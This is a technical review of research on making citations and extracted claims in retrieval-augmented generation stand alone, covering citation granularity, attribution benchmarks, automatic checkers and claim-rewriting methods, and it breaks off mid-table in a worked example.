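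Quoting full sentences adds little reading. Hirsch and colleagues estimate that the evidence for one fact takes about 279 characters when quoted as whole sentences, roughly twice the length of exact spans but a small fraction of the length of whole documents. Quoting the full sentence still doesn't help when the name the reader needs is in a different one.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a more selective remedy in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their example, a user asks when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site, and the system answers 1981. The source sentence begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef" and goes on to list threats such as pollution. It does not name the reef, and more than half of it is irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues would leave out the threats and add the nearest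 earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef, so a reader can check the two-part citation without searching for which reef it means.

Chen and colleagues annotated 800 questions and answers and found that half needed text from more than one place. That half includes questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, and HotpotQA, one of the three datasets they used, consists of such questions. They also selected the examples to cover different kinds of citation. For both reasons, the figure doesn't mean that half of all citations lack a subject.

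More recent models can quote enough text, but many don't. In a clinical study, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same guideline sections and told it to write claims that stand alone, which removed most of the difficulty in writing the claims. The judge model saw only the question, the claim and the quotes. GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6% of its claims, about twice the share for Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3 fully supported 33.1%. After the search for better quotes, GPT-5.4 reached 92.7% and Kimi K3 88.4%, with Claude Opus 5 not far behind.

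Most of the difference between these models came from which words they chose to quote. The length of their claims explains part of the difference, since a claim with four details needs a longer quote than a claim with one. A system could still recover much of the missing support by checking each claim against its quote and looking for more text when the quote doesn't fully support it.

### Sentences or paragraphs

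A system can also cite paragraphs instead of single sentences. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves the citations themselves. Four open models, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, answered 585 questions using the complete document for each. Software divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited chunks by number. The text stayed the same at every chunk size.

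Larger chunks contain more text, which would give them an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements in the same range of citation volume *V*, which is the number of cited chunks multiplied by *k*, the number of sentences per chunk. Eight one-sentence chunks and one eight-sentence chunk both have a volume of 8.

A judge model scored the citations on two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant to the statement. Recall, *R*, is 1 if all the cited chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The overall score is

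*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The smallest chunks never gave the best citations. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and volume range, the best chunks had four or eight sentences, about the size of a paragraph, and in the other four they were larger. Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size raised F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 8 to 15 cited sentences, F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with chunks of eight. Answer quality barely changed. When Wang and colleagues combined all the volumes, the chunk size with the best citations changed each model's correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

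The main example is a question about Alberic III. The source describes the relevant relationship across three consecutive sentences, but only the first names him. When each sentence was a separate chunk, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named him. This is the opposite of the Great Barrier Reef case, because the citation identifies the subject but omits the fact. When the three sentences formed one chunk, the citation contained both.

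The best size also depended on the task. For the same Llama model, with 16 to 31 cited sentences, chunks of 16 worked best for summarizing government reports, where the evidence spans paragraphs. Chunks of four worked best for questions that combine facts from different articles.

These results probably overstate the benefit of larger chunks, because of how Wang and colleagues calculate precision. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and two of them contain all the evidence. If each sentence is its own chunk, two of the eight chunks are relevant, so precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. If the eight sentences form one chunk, that chunk is relevant, so precision and F1 are both 1, even though the reader has the same text.

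Wang and colleagues respond that recall does not depend on where the boundaries are, and that it usually fell when the chunks became very large. That fall shows that larger chunks are not always better, but it is weaker evidence on whether single sentences are too small. In seven of the 16 combinations, recall was already highest with the smallest chunks, so all of the improvement in F1 came from precision. In the other nine, six of which involved the two largest models, recall rose at first as the chunks grew. These nine are the best evidence in the study that dividing a passage into sentences loses real support.

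Comparing statements with the same citation volume doesn't control for their difficulty, either. When a model cites chunks of eight sentences, a single chunk gives even an easy statement a volume of 8. When it cites single sentences, it must collect eight to reach that volume, which it may do mainly for complicated statements. The comparison that gave Llama 0.372 and 0.667 included 339 statements with single sentences and 1,077 with chunks of eight.

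Wang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem of difficulty, though not the problem with precision. They chose the best chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half, without sorting the statements by volume. F1 was 16% to 30% higher with these chunk sizes than with single sentences.

Smaller chunks did not always give readers less to read. Among statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, models that had to cite sentences individually cited about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond the citation if chunks were one or two sentences long. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. This was their impression, as they did not time themselves.

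The best-supported compromise is to show the reader a paragraph and highlight the exact words within it. Slobodkin and colleagues' annotators, who worked with highlights inside documents, took about half as long to check summaries and 60% as long to check answers. A reader who sees "the reef" in a highlight can find its name a line or two above. An automatic checker should receive the paragraph too.

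If the claim is still a fragment, a longer passage can make the checker more likely to accept it wrongly. The Tarnby article gave the prices of two bridges, so showing the checker more of the article made "It cost £11,000" easier to accept. The subject's name may also appear only in the title, so the system has to cite the title as well or add the name to the passage.

### Removing sentences to see which ones mattered

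All of these methods look for text that supports a statement. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for the text that caused the model to write the statement. The two can differ. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no text supports the result, but the misread sentence still caused it. If a model learned a fact in training, the source may support the fact without having influenced the answer.

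ContextCite finds causes by removing source sentences and measuring what happens:

1. It removes a random selection of sentences, giving each one a 50% chance of staying.
2. It calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what is left.
3. It repeats this with other random selections. In the experiments, 32 were enough even for a source with 98 sentences.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the result from the sentences that stayed in.

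The formula is

logit *p*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of the statement, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if it did not. The logit converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, which is easier to predict with a sum. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score for sentence *i*. Few sentences usually matter to any one statement, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero.

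A high score doesn't make a sentence understandable by itself. In one example, a Llama model answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The top-scoring source names Wilson and the album. The second-highest-scoring source supports the part about King Crimson, but refers to Wilson only as "he".

Missing context can also hide a source completely. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was born in 1990, then adds, "He is 34 years old." The source gives only the year of birth. When ContextCite tests the sentence about his age, the model's input still includes its previous sentence, which contains the year. Removing the year from the source may therefore have little effect, and ContextCite may find no source for the age, even though the age depends on that year.

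Pronouns in the source cause a different problem, because removing one sentence can change the meaning of the next. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a source in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and the next sentence is "He sometimes visits San Francisco", where "he" means Charlie. If ContextCite removes only the sentence about Charlie, "he" now means John, so the experiment adds false information when it was only supposed to remove some.

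The formula can't fully represent a statement that depends on two sentences together. Suppose the model writes that Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco, and this is likely only when the source includes both the sentence about Charlie and the one about San Francisco. Let *H* be the increase in the logit when both are present, with no increase otherwise. Before any penalty for using many sentences, the best-fitting sum gives each of the two a weight of *H*/2. This divides the credit sensibly and gives a full share to the sentence with the name, which methods for choosing short spans tend to omit. But the sum also predicts an increase of *H*/4 from the San Francisco sentence alone, when the true increase is zero, and only 3*H*/4 from both. Removing whole paragraphs instead of sentences would keep "Charlie" and "he" together, but the scores wouldn't show which sentence in the paragraph mattered.

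## How the loss is measured

Whether a sentence counts as having lost its context depends on what the annotator can see. An annotator with the source open can often work out who "he" is without noticing that the answer never identifies him. Researchers measuring lost context must therefore decide how much of the answer and the source to show annotators, and when.

### Hiding the source from annotators

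Rashkin and colleagues turned their definition of AIS into a two-stage test. Annotators first see the system's output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and say whether all the information in the output is interpretable. If they say it is, they then see the source and decide whether it supports all of that information. Five annotators judge each output, and the majority decides.

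Annotators don't see the source at first because they may fill small gaps in a machine's answer without thinking, as listeners do in conversation, especially when a source on the screen supplies the missing information. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict. Their annotators rejected the sentence "On 18 July 2016, 8,777 were suspended", which leaves out who or what was suspended. With the source table in view, an annotator could have matched the date and the number and accepted the sentence.

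The test produces two rates, and the AIS score covers only the outputs that passed the first stage. The results for 200 news articles show why both rates matter:

| Summaries | Interpretable | Attributable, among the interpretable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the article (MatchSum) | 90.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| Partly copied (Pointer-Generator) | 90.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| Written in new words (BigBird) | 90.0% | 87.2% | 78.5% |
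| Written by journalists | 86.0% | 54.1% | 46.5% |

MatchSum copies text from the article word for word, so it can hardly invent anything. Annotators still could not fully understand 20 of its 200 summaries. Across the whole study, common reasons for this judgment were ambiguous pronouns, omitted words and garbled repetition. The journalists' summaries did no better, probably because they were highlights that readers originally saw beside a headline and a picture.

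These systems date from 2017 to 2020, so the numbers are out of date, but they still show how misleading the AIS score can be by itself. In the study's conversation task, a small model without special training scored 82.6%, not far below the 87.9% it scored after training. But only 43% of its answers were interpretable before training, compared with 99% after.

### Disagreement about what is understandable

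The first stage, judging interpretability, is also the less reliable one. On news summaries, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance) was 0.46 for interpretability and 0.69 for attribution. Two of the researchers then judged 50 of the summaries as experts. Alpha between annotators and experts was 0.61 for attribution but within 0.04 of zero for interpretability, even though 60% of the individual interpretability judgements matched.

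The experts were stricter than the annotators and rejected two summaries that the annotators accepted. In one, a Dr Russell promises that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, with no mention of what they would be tasting. The other begins "in fact, it's an advert", with nothing before it for "it" to refer to. The 90% in the table is therefore probably too high.

Rashkin and colleagues accept this leniency because they use the first stage only as a filter for the attribution question, which is reasonable if one only wants to measure attribution. For someone studying lost context, though, the first stage is the measurement itself, and trained annotators and experts agreed on it no better than chance.

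Missing context in the source also affected the scores, because annotators did not flag every source with unresolved references. One answer stated that Ann Veneman received an award in 2009, but the retrieved passage referred to her only as "she" and "veneman". Three of the five annotators judged the answer unattributable. Naming differences like this caused most of the disagreements between annotators and experts about attribution in conversations. For example, annotators accepted a passage about "mayer" as evidence about John Mayer, but the experts did not.

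### AutoAIS step by step

Human AIS judgements are slow. By the end of the study, annotators still took more than four minutes per news summary, and each summary needed five of them. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an automatic version to evaluate a system that searches for evidence and then edits a model's text to agree with it. Their AutoAIS has four steps:

1. Software splits the text *y* into sentences.
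2. A rewriting model trained on Choi and colleagues' data receives the question or conversation, the whole text and the sentence to rewrite. It returns a standalone version *s′*, or reports that none is needed or possible.
3. An entailment model compares *s′* with each snippet of evidence *e* and gives the probability that *e* entails it.
4. Each sentence keeps its highest probability from any one snippet, and the text's score is the average over its sentences.

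As a formula, where *A* is the set of snippets and |*y*| the number of sentences,

AutoAIS(*y*, *A*) = (1/|*y*|) Σ maxₑ NLI(*e*, *s′*).

NLI stands for natural language inference, another name for the entailment task.

This version rewrites the sentence in step 2, whereas the sentence check of Gao, Yen and colleagues gives the entailment model the sentence unchanged. Papers call both methods AutoAIS, so two AutoAIS scores may not be comparable.

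The software also discards any rewrite whose length differs from the original's by more than four tokens. A rewrite can therefore change "He was 25 years old" to "George Harrison was 25 years old", but it can't add the clause about the release of "Wonderwall Music", so the claim still has no date.

Step 4 requires a single snippet to support the whole sentence, and a snippet is at most four consecutive sentences from a web page. Gao, Dai and colleagues gave their human annotators the same rule. In their example, a model writes that the South Carolina Gamecocks won the 2017 women's college basketball tournament and that the final score was 67–55. One snippet reports that South Carolina beat Mississippi State 67–55 for its first national championship, but it doesn't give the year or name the tournament. Another gives the tournament's dates and venue but not the winner. Gao, Dai and colleagues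 instructed annotators to reject both of the model's statements.

The sentence "The final score is 67-55" would match the first snippet perfectly if read alone. The annotators reject the match because they read the sentence as a statement about the 2017 tournament, and the snippet doesn't identify its game as part of that tournament. The annotators' rule prevents false support, but it also penalizes snippets that have lost their context, and a rejection can't show which of these problems caused it.

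On one set of questions, AutoAIS scores correlated with human labels at 0.74, and the errors tended to be unsupported sentences that AutoAIS accepted. Before any editing, its average scores for the three sets of texts (45.6%, 37.6% and 18.8%) were also higher than those people gave (35.4%, 24.5% and 13.2%). Hirsch and colleagues later found larger gaps in both directions.

### Comparing support before and after rewriting

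To isolate the effect of missing context in the answer, one can check every claim twice against the same evidence, once as written (*o*) and once as a standalone claim (*m*). Hirsch and colleagues did this in *LAQuer*. Let *n* be the number of claims. Some claims pass as written and fail as standalone claims. Call their number *lost*. Others fail as written and pass as standalone claims. Call their number *gained*. Then

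change in the support rate = (*gained* − *lost*) / *n*,

share of verdicts that changed = (*gained* + *lost*) / *n*.

Studies usually report only the change in the support rate, which can be zero when many verdicts have changed.

Suppose a model writes an answer about the two bridges in Tarnby, and software splits it into ten atomic facts. A checker compares each fact with the article and accepts seven. After someone makes all ten facts standalone, the checker again accepts seven. The support rate is 70% both times, but four verdicts have changed:

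- "It cost £11,000" and "It opened in 1911" were about the footbridge. The checker accepted them as written because the article gives that price and year for the road bridge. It rejects them once "it" becomes "the Tarnby footbridge".
- "Her brother designed the other one" and "The other one cost £8,000 more" were correct statements about the road bridge. The checker rejected them as written because it could not tell what "the other one" was. It accepts them once they name both bridges and the Calders.

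| | Accepted as standalone | Rejected as standalone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted as written** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Rejected as written** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The totals in the margins do not determine the four numbers inside the table. With seven acceptances each time, zero, two, four or six verdicts could have changed. The same is true of published results. *LAQuer* reports a fall from 80.3% to 58.0% for Attribute First's spans, which is consistent with anywhere from 22% to 62% of verdicts having changed.

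Even the full table does not show why a verdict changed. A claim may go from accepted to rejected because the rewrite exposed false support, because the cited span lacks a name that appears elsewhere in the document, or because the rewriter added something false. If the whole document supports the standalone claim (*D* ⊨ *m*), the span was too short. If it does not (*D* ⊭ *m*), someone still has to compare the rewrite with the answer to find out whether the answer or the rewriter was wrong.

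### Does the missing context change the verdict?

Besides producing poor agreement, asking people whether a claim stands alone can miss claims that look complete but could mislead a fact-checker. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations". In the original sentence, he expressed that support on a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker that finds evidence that he opposes healthcare regulation might call the claim false, although that evidence does not contradict the original sentence.

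The opposite also happens. A claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount does not name the court, but only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ignore how complete a claim looks and test whether adding the missing context changes the outcome of a fact-check:

1. A language model writes the most fully specified version of a claim *C*, called *C*max, from the question and the preceding five sentences. It may also decide that *C* is already complete.
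2. A search program looks for evidence for *C* and, separately, for *C*max.
3. A model judges whether each version has support in its own evidence. If *C* does, the model also judges whether the evidence for *C* supports *C*max.

They applied the test to claims that four methods had extracted from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. One of the methods was Claimify, which they had developed themselves. The table gives the possible outcomes, with Claimify's results when the evidence came from Google:

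| *C* | *C*max | Does the evidence for *C* support *C*max? | Counted as | Claimify's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already complete | – | – | Good | 16.3% |
| Supported | Supported | Yes | Good | 47.6% |
| Supported | Supported | No | Bad | 7.9% |
| Supported | Unsupported | Yes | Good | 5.8% |
| Supported | Unsupported | No | Bad | 6.5% |
| Unsupported | Supported | – | Bad | 5.0% |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | – | Good | 10.8% |

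The third row is false support with a correct verdict. In the example from Metropolitansky and Larson, *C* is "Miller has been described as an architect", from a sentence about Trump's immigration policies. A search for *C* might find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search for *C*max finds Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. Both versions pass, so a test that compared only the two verdicts would miss that a citation to John Miller is badly wrong.

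Claimify did slightly better than the other methods, DnD, SAFE and VeriScore. With evidence from Google, 80.6% of its claims had good outcomes, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for the others. With evidence from Bing, the figures were 80.5% for Claimify and 78.6% to 79.3% for the others, and Claimify's lead over VeriScore was no longer statistically significant.

The similarity between the methods is arguably more informative than their ranking. Across the methods, 84% to 90% of claims lacked some context that *C*max could supply. Only 23% to 25% of these incomplete claims had a bad outcome with Google's evidence, so by this test the missing context usually did no harm.

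Some of the bad outcomes are probably due to luck in searching. *C*max implies *C*, so any evidence for *C*max also supports *C*. When *C* failed and *C*max passed, the search for *C* must have missed useful evidence, unless the judge model made a mistake. This happened with 5.0% of Claimify's claims. With 5.8%, the search for *C*max missed evidence that the search for *C* found. The other three methods show the same pattern with both search engines, so adding all available context did not, on balance, help the search. Searching twice for the same claim would show how often verdicts change by chance.

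A citation check doesn't have this problem because it would compare *C* and *C*max against the same cited span. A perfect checker's verdict could change only from accepting *C* to rejecting *C*max, and each change would identify a detail that the span does not support.

The test also depends on the quality of *C*max. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 outputs of the first step, 20 for each extraction method, and judged 76 valid. In three of the four failures, the model had added outside knowledge, such as the fact that conventional cars have internal combustion engines. In the fourth, it left "new" unexplained in a claim about a new Pulitzer Prize category.

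A pass rate of 95% is good, but a sample of 80 leaves a margin of error of several points, and the extraction methods differ by only about two points. The review also covered only the writing of *C*max, not the searches or verdicts that followed. The test is therefore better for roughly estimating how often missing context matters than for ranking methods this close.

### When rewriting made no difference

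*MiniCheck* (2024) provides the strongest evidence against worrying about context in the answer. It introduced several small, cheap checkers and a benchmark of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. In seven of the datasets, the claims were sentences that may need their context. GPT-4 rewrote these using the preceding sentences, and each checker then judged the rewritten claims.

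The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages over all ten datasets:

| Checker | Original claims | After rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 74.1 | −0.6 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 72.4 | −0.3 |
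| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 71.2 | −1.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 67.7 | −0.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 60.8 | −1.3 |

Rewriting the claims did not improve any checker, and it raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the benchmark from $107 to $161. *MiniCheck* concludes that checkers can often guess missing context fairly well, particularly when the retrieval method already ensures that the claim and document share a context. It still recommends rewriting claims before searching for evidence, and predicts that rewriting will matter more as answers become more complex.

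The averages understate any effect, because they include three datasets in which GPT-4 rewrote nothing. In the other seven, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims:

| Dataset | Claims changed | GPT-4, before → after | MiniCheck-FT5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 11% | 87.8 → 87.0 | 86.2 → 86.2 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 33% | 71.4 → 71.5 | 73.6 → 74.0 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 33% | 79.9 → 79.2 | 77.3 → 75.6 |
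| ClaimVerify | 35% | 67.6 → 66.2 | 74.6 → 73.0 |
| WiCE | 39% | 80.4 → 80.3 | 72.2 → 69.7 |
| ExpertQA | 47% | 59.2 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 58.4 |
| LFQA | 57% | 83.1 → 86.4 | 85.2 → 85.2 |

GPT-4's average didn't change, but its score rose 3.3 points on LFQA, the dataset with the most rewritten claims, and fell 1.4 on ClaimVerify. Its only other sizable gain was on ExpertQA, which had the second-highest share of rewritten claims. These gains fit the idea that rewriting helps a strong checker when many claims need it, but seven datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and MiniCheck-FT5 doesn't follow it.

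Large changes in accuracy were never likely. Suppose GPT-4 rewrites 35% of the claims in a dataset, and missing context had caused a wrong verdict on one in ten of these. Even if rewriting corrected every such verdict and caused no new errors, accuracy would rise by only about 3.5 points. A few bad rewrites would cancel much of that. The change in accuracy is also a net figure, so it can hide corrected verdicts and new errors that offset each other, as with the ten facts about Tarnby.

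The result could mean that context seldom matters to a verdict, or that it matters but the documents in these tests already supply it. For example, if a document is about one woman, a checker has only one candidate for "she" in the claim. If the second explanation is right, rewriting should start to matter when the evidence is cut down or describes several candidates.

The *LAQuer* results for news summaries favor the second reading, because making facts standalone sharply reduced their support from short spans but not from whole documents. Chiang and Lee's biographies cover the case of several candidates. A biography that mixed up people who shared a name could get a perfect score when its facts were checked one by one.

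*MiniCheck* therefore shows that rewriting brings little benefit when a checker has a whole document on the right subject. Many systems are in that position and can skip the rewriting. The result doesn't show that a checker can do without context when its evidence is a single sentence or a document about two bridges.

### How current benchmarks handle context

Newer benchmarks often leave the sentence unchanged and show the judge more text. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia." In an AutoAIS check without rewriting, the entailment model isn't given the context that identifies "it" as Newton's first law. CiteEval's automatic judge gets the whole response in one prompt and goes through its statements in order.

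The judge first decides where each statement came from, because not every statement needs a citation. In the human annotations for the benchmark, 87.0% of statements came from the retrieved passages and 9.3% came from earlier statements in the response, such as a sentence that begins "Therefore" and gives the result of a calculation. The rest repeated the question or drew on the model's own knowledge. For statements from the passages, the judge proposes changes to the citations, such as adding missing evidence, and rates them from 1 to 5. Its input includes all the retrieved passages, even those the response did not cite.

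CiteEval's ratings of single statements correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for AutoAIS. Context explains only part of this difference. CiteEval uses GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one behind AutoAIS. An entailment-style measure that also uses GPT-4o reached 0.61. Xu and colleagues also fitted part of CiteEval to human ratings, which cover matters such as redundant citations and source credibility.

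Showing the judge all the passages also makes lost context harder to study, because the judge can then identify the subject of a cited passage that never names it. CiteEval's category for missing evidence may cover some of these cases, but it doesn't separate a missing name from a missing fact.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests each response against a source document without cutting either text. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and judge models decide whether the document supports the full response. A response fails if it contains one unsupported claim. Pronouns keep their antecedents in both texts, so decontextualization failures in the sense used here cannot arise.

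But judges miss errors when they assess a long response all at once. Jacovi and colleagues tried several prompts on 402 human-labelled responses. With a prompt that asked about the response as a whole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 73% of the responses with unsupported claims, GPT-4o 94% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 95%. With a prompt that worked span by span, these figures fell to 21%, 65% and 79%, but Claude also wrongly rejected 22% of the accurate responses, up from 7%. Each judge in the final benchmark uses the prompt that worked best for it overall, and the judges still accepted between 32% and 56% of the responses with unsupported claims.

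These judges are from 2024, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that a judge should check an answer in small pieces while seeing the whole answer. FACTS Grounding doesn't require citations, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to produce a quotation that a reader could check.

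## Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

A checker can examine each piece of an answer separately if a rewriter first adds the context that piece needs. The rewriter receives a sentence and some of the surrounding text, and returns either a standalone claim or a notice that it can't produce one. The earliest automatic rewriters learned from thousands of human-written examples. Most later ones are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions.

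### Models trained on Wikipedia

Choi and colleagues built two rewriters in 2021. Both received the article's title, the section headings and the paragraph containing the sentence. The simpler one relied on coreference resolution, which means finding the words in a text that refer to the same thing:

1. A coreference model groups those words. One group might contain "Taylor Swift" and "she".
2. For each group with a member in the sentence, the software looks for an earlier and longer mention.
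3. If it finds one, it copies it in, so "She" becomes "Taylor Swift".

This method cannot delete "for instance", add a missing modifier or mark a sentence as impossible to fix. On sentences that every annotator had edited, its output matched one of the human versions only 13% of the time.

The other rewriter, based on Google's T5 language model, matched a human version 32% of the time. Choi and colleagues trained it on most of their annotated sentences. It first labels each sentence as needing no edits, fixable or unfixable. It then outputs the sentence, edited only if it was labeled fixable.

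Two of the researchers compared 100 of T5's rewrites with human rewrites of the same sentences. They judged 67.5% of T5's rewrites and 78.5% of the human ones correct and sufficient. T5 seldom invented facts, and its usual fault was editing too little. It edited 61% of the test sentences, while people edited 77%. It also relied heavily on the title, so it could name the article's subject but sometimes left other people or things unclear.

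T5 declined to rewrite only 5% of sentences, labelling them impossible to fix, while annotators gave that label to 12%. It agreed with the annotators on whether a sentence could be fixed 89% of the time, but a program that called every sentence fixable would have agreed 88% of the time.

The share of sentences that need rewriting depends on how a system selects them. In *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024), software picked the sentences most central to each document. Of 1,231 sentences, 80% needed no rewriting and 10% were impossible to rewrite. A much smaller share of the sentences in Choi and colleagues' set stood alone, partly because it had no opening sentences.

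### Editing by instruction

Collecting thousands of human rewrites is expensive, and a model trained on Wikipedia may do badly on other text. Kane and Schubert (2023), in *Get the Gist?*, instead gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 20 examples of each kind of edit. The model dealt in turn with unclear pronouns and definite phrases, partial names, discourse markers and missing modifiers. For each kind of edit:

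1. The model puts brackets around the words that need changing, or inserts empty brackets where something is missing.
2. Software checks that nothing else in the sentence has changed.
3. The model fills in or replaces what is in the brackets.
4. Software checks that the words outside the brackets are still roughly the same. If the model keeps failing a check, the software discards that edit.

Before deleting or adding anything, the model also decides whether the sentence is already clear enough to leave alone.

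Kane and Schubert split up the work because the model tended to hallucinate when asked to make an edit in one go. The software checks limit where the model can make changes, but not what it puts in the brackets. The instructions for pronouns allow replacements from "general knowledge", so the model may add a name that is not in the text.

The last check is also loose. It takes all the distinct words outside the brackets in the two versions and requires only that half of them appear in both. "[It] cost £3,000 to build" could become "[The footbridge] cost £11,000 to build" and pass, because three of the five distinct words appear in both.

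Kane and Schubert judged 74.5% of the model's rewrites valid, compared with 87.5% of human rewrites. T5 scored lower, but so did the human rewrites in that study, which used different sentences. The gap between model and human was similar in both studies, at 13 points in Kane and Schubert's and 11 in T5's.

Of the rewrites that both researchers rejected, 15 still had an unclear pronoun or definite phrase, 4 lacked a modifier and 2 kept a discourse marker. Unlike T5, this method also edited too often, changing 91% of the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 78% for people. On transcribed telephone conversations, with the same Wikipedia examples as a guide, it lengthened sentences by 34% on average, compared with 8% for people.

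### Asking what is missing

In scientific papers, the missing context is often several pages away. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) found that the title, section heading and surrounding paragraph were enough to rewrite only 20% of their extracts. The figure for Wikipedia sentences is 80% to 90%. Five computer scientists took an average of 299 seconds to rewrite a scientific extract by hand and 88 seconds to rewrite a Wikipedia sentence.

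Newman and colleagues therefore separated working out what is missing from writing it in:

1. A model reads the extract and writes the questions that a reader would need answered.
2. A search program finds the three most relevant paragraphs in the paper and any works the extract cites, and a model answers the questions from them.
3. A model adds the answers to the extract in square brackets. In one example, "Our" becomes "Our [Transformer model]".

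Brackets around words the model adds to a quotation show readers that those words are not from the paper. This matters when the quotation is also the evidence for an answer, because without brackets readers could mistake the edited version for the original.

Two of the researchers found only 38% of the rewrites convincing, compared with 33% when a model did everything from a single prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. They found even the human rewrites convincing only 42% of the time. Of the model's rewrites, 45% still left out something relevant or raised new questions, and 24% did not bracket the changes properly.

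When models wrote the questions, answered them and rewrote the claim, the automatic score for adding the right words was 0.146. It rose to 0.527 when people supplied the questions and answers, so rewriting was not the main difficulty. Answering the questions lowered the score most. These models are from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are much better at reading long papers. On Wikipedia, the three steps did slightly worse than a single prompt, so they seem worthwhile only when the context is hard to find.

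### Rewriting before, during or after splitting

Fact-checking systems usually have to rewrite an answer and split it into atomic facts. They differ in which they do first.

SAFE, a 2024 system that checks facts with Google searches, has a model break each sentence into atomic facts without any context, then revise each fact using the whole answer. The system then checks the fact's relevance, writes a search query, runs the search and gives a verdict. This is expensive because, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes, long answers usually contain hundreds of atomic facts.

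The same paper introduces BAFE, a checker that needs less computation. It first compares each fact, as written, with a Wikipedia page, and rewrites only those that fail. This can rescue a true fragment that was rejected for lack of context, but it doesn't catch false support. If the first check accepted "It cost £11,000" because the figure matched the wrong bridge, BAFE would never rewrite the claim.

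*VERISCORE* (2024) rewrites and splits sentences in one step. The model receives a marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after. It extracts claims about single events or states, with the modifiers needed to identify them, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. If a name appears only four sentences earlier, the model doesn't receive it.

Claimify, the method of Metropolitansky and Larson, rewrites before splitting. Its input is a question and an answer, and it has three stages:

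1. **Selection.** For each sentence, a model sees the question and the five sentences on either side. It drops sentences with nothing to check and removes opinions from the rest.
2. **Disambiguation.** With the question and the five preceding sentences in view, the model looks for words that could refer to different things and grammar that allows different readings. It resolves them if it can, and completes partial names if the full name is available.
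3. **Decomposition.** The model splits the clarified sentence into standalone claims. Square brackets usually mark information that the original sentence only implied, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify produces three outputs at each of the first two stages and continues only if at least two succeed.

Unlike other methods, Claimify can leave out a sentence because it is ambiguous. If a group of readers would not be likely to agree on the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.

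One sentence it declined cites CNN for the view that solar power is among the best responses to the climate crisis, then adds that solar could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". The context does not give the current year, and the prediction could be CNN's or the chatbot's own. A rewriter that guessed could wrongly attribute the prediction to CNN.

Metropolitansky and Larson's figures suggest that such cases are rare. Of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers, 5,900 were left after they removed malformed sentences and those that Claimify couldn't disambiguate. About 8% of the original sentences, or roughly 520, were malformed, so Claimify failed to disambiguate only about 70 well-formed sentences, or around 1% of the total.

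### An answer with one ambiguous sentence

Suppose a user asks who designed the bridges in Tarnby, and a model gives a three-sentence answer. Claimify's procedure would treat it roughly as follows:

| Sentence in the answer | After selection | After disambiguation | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
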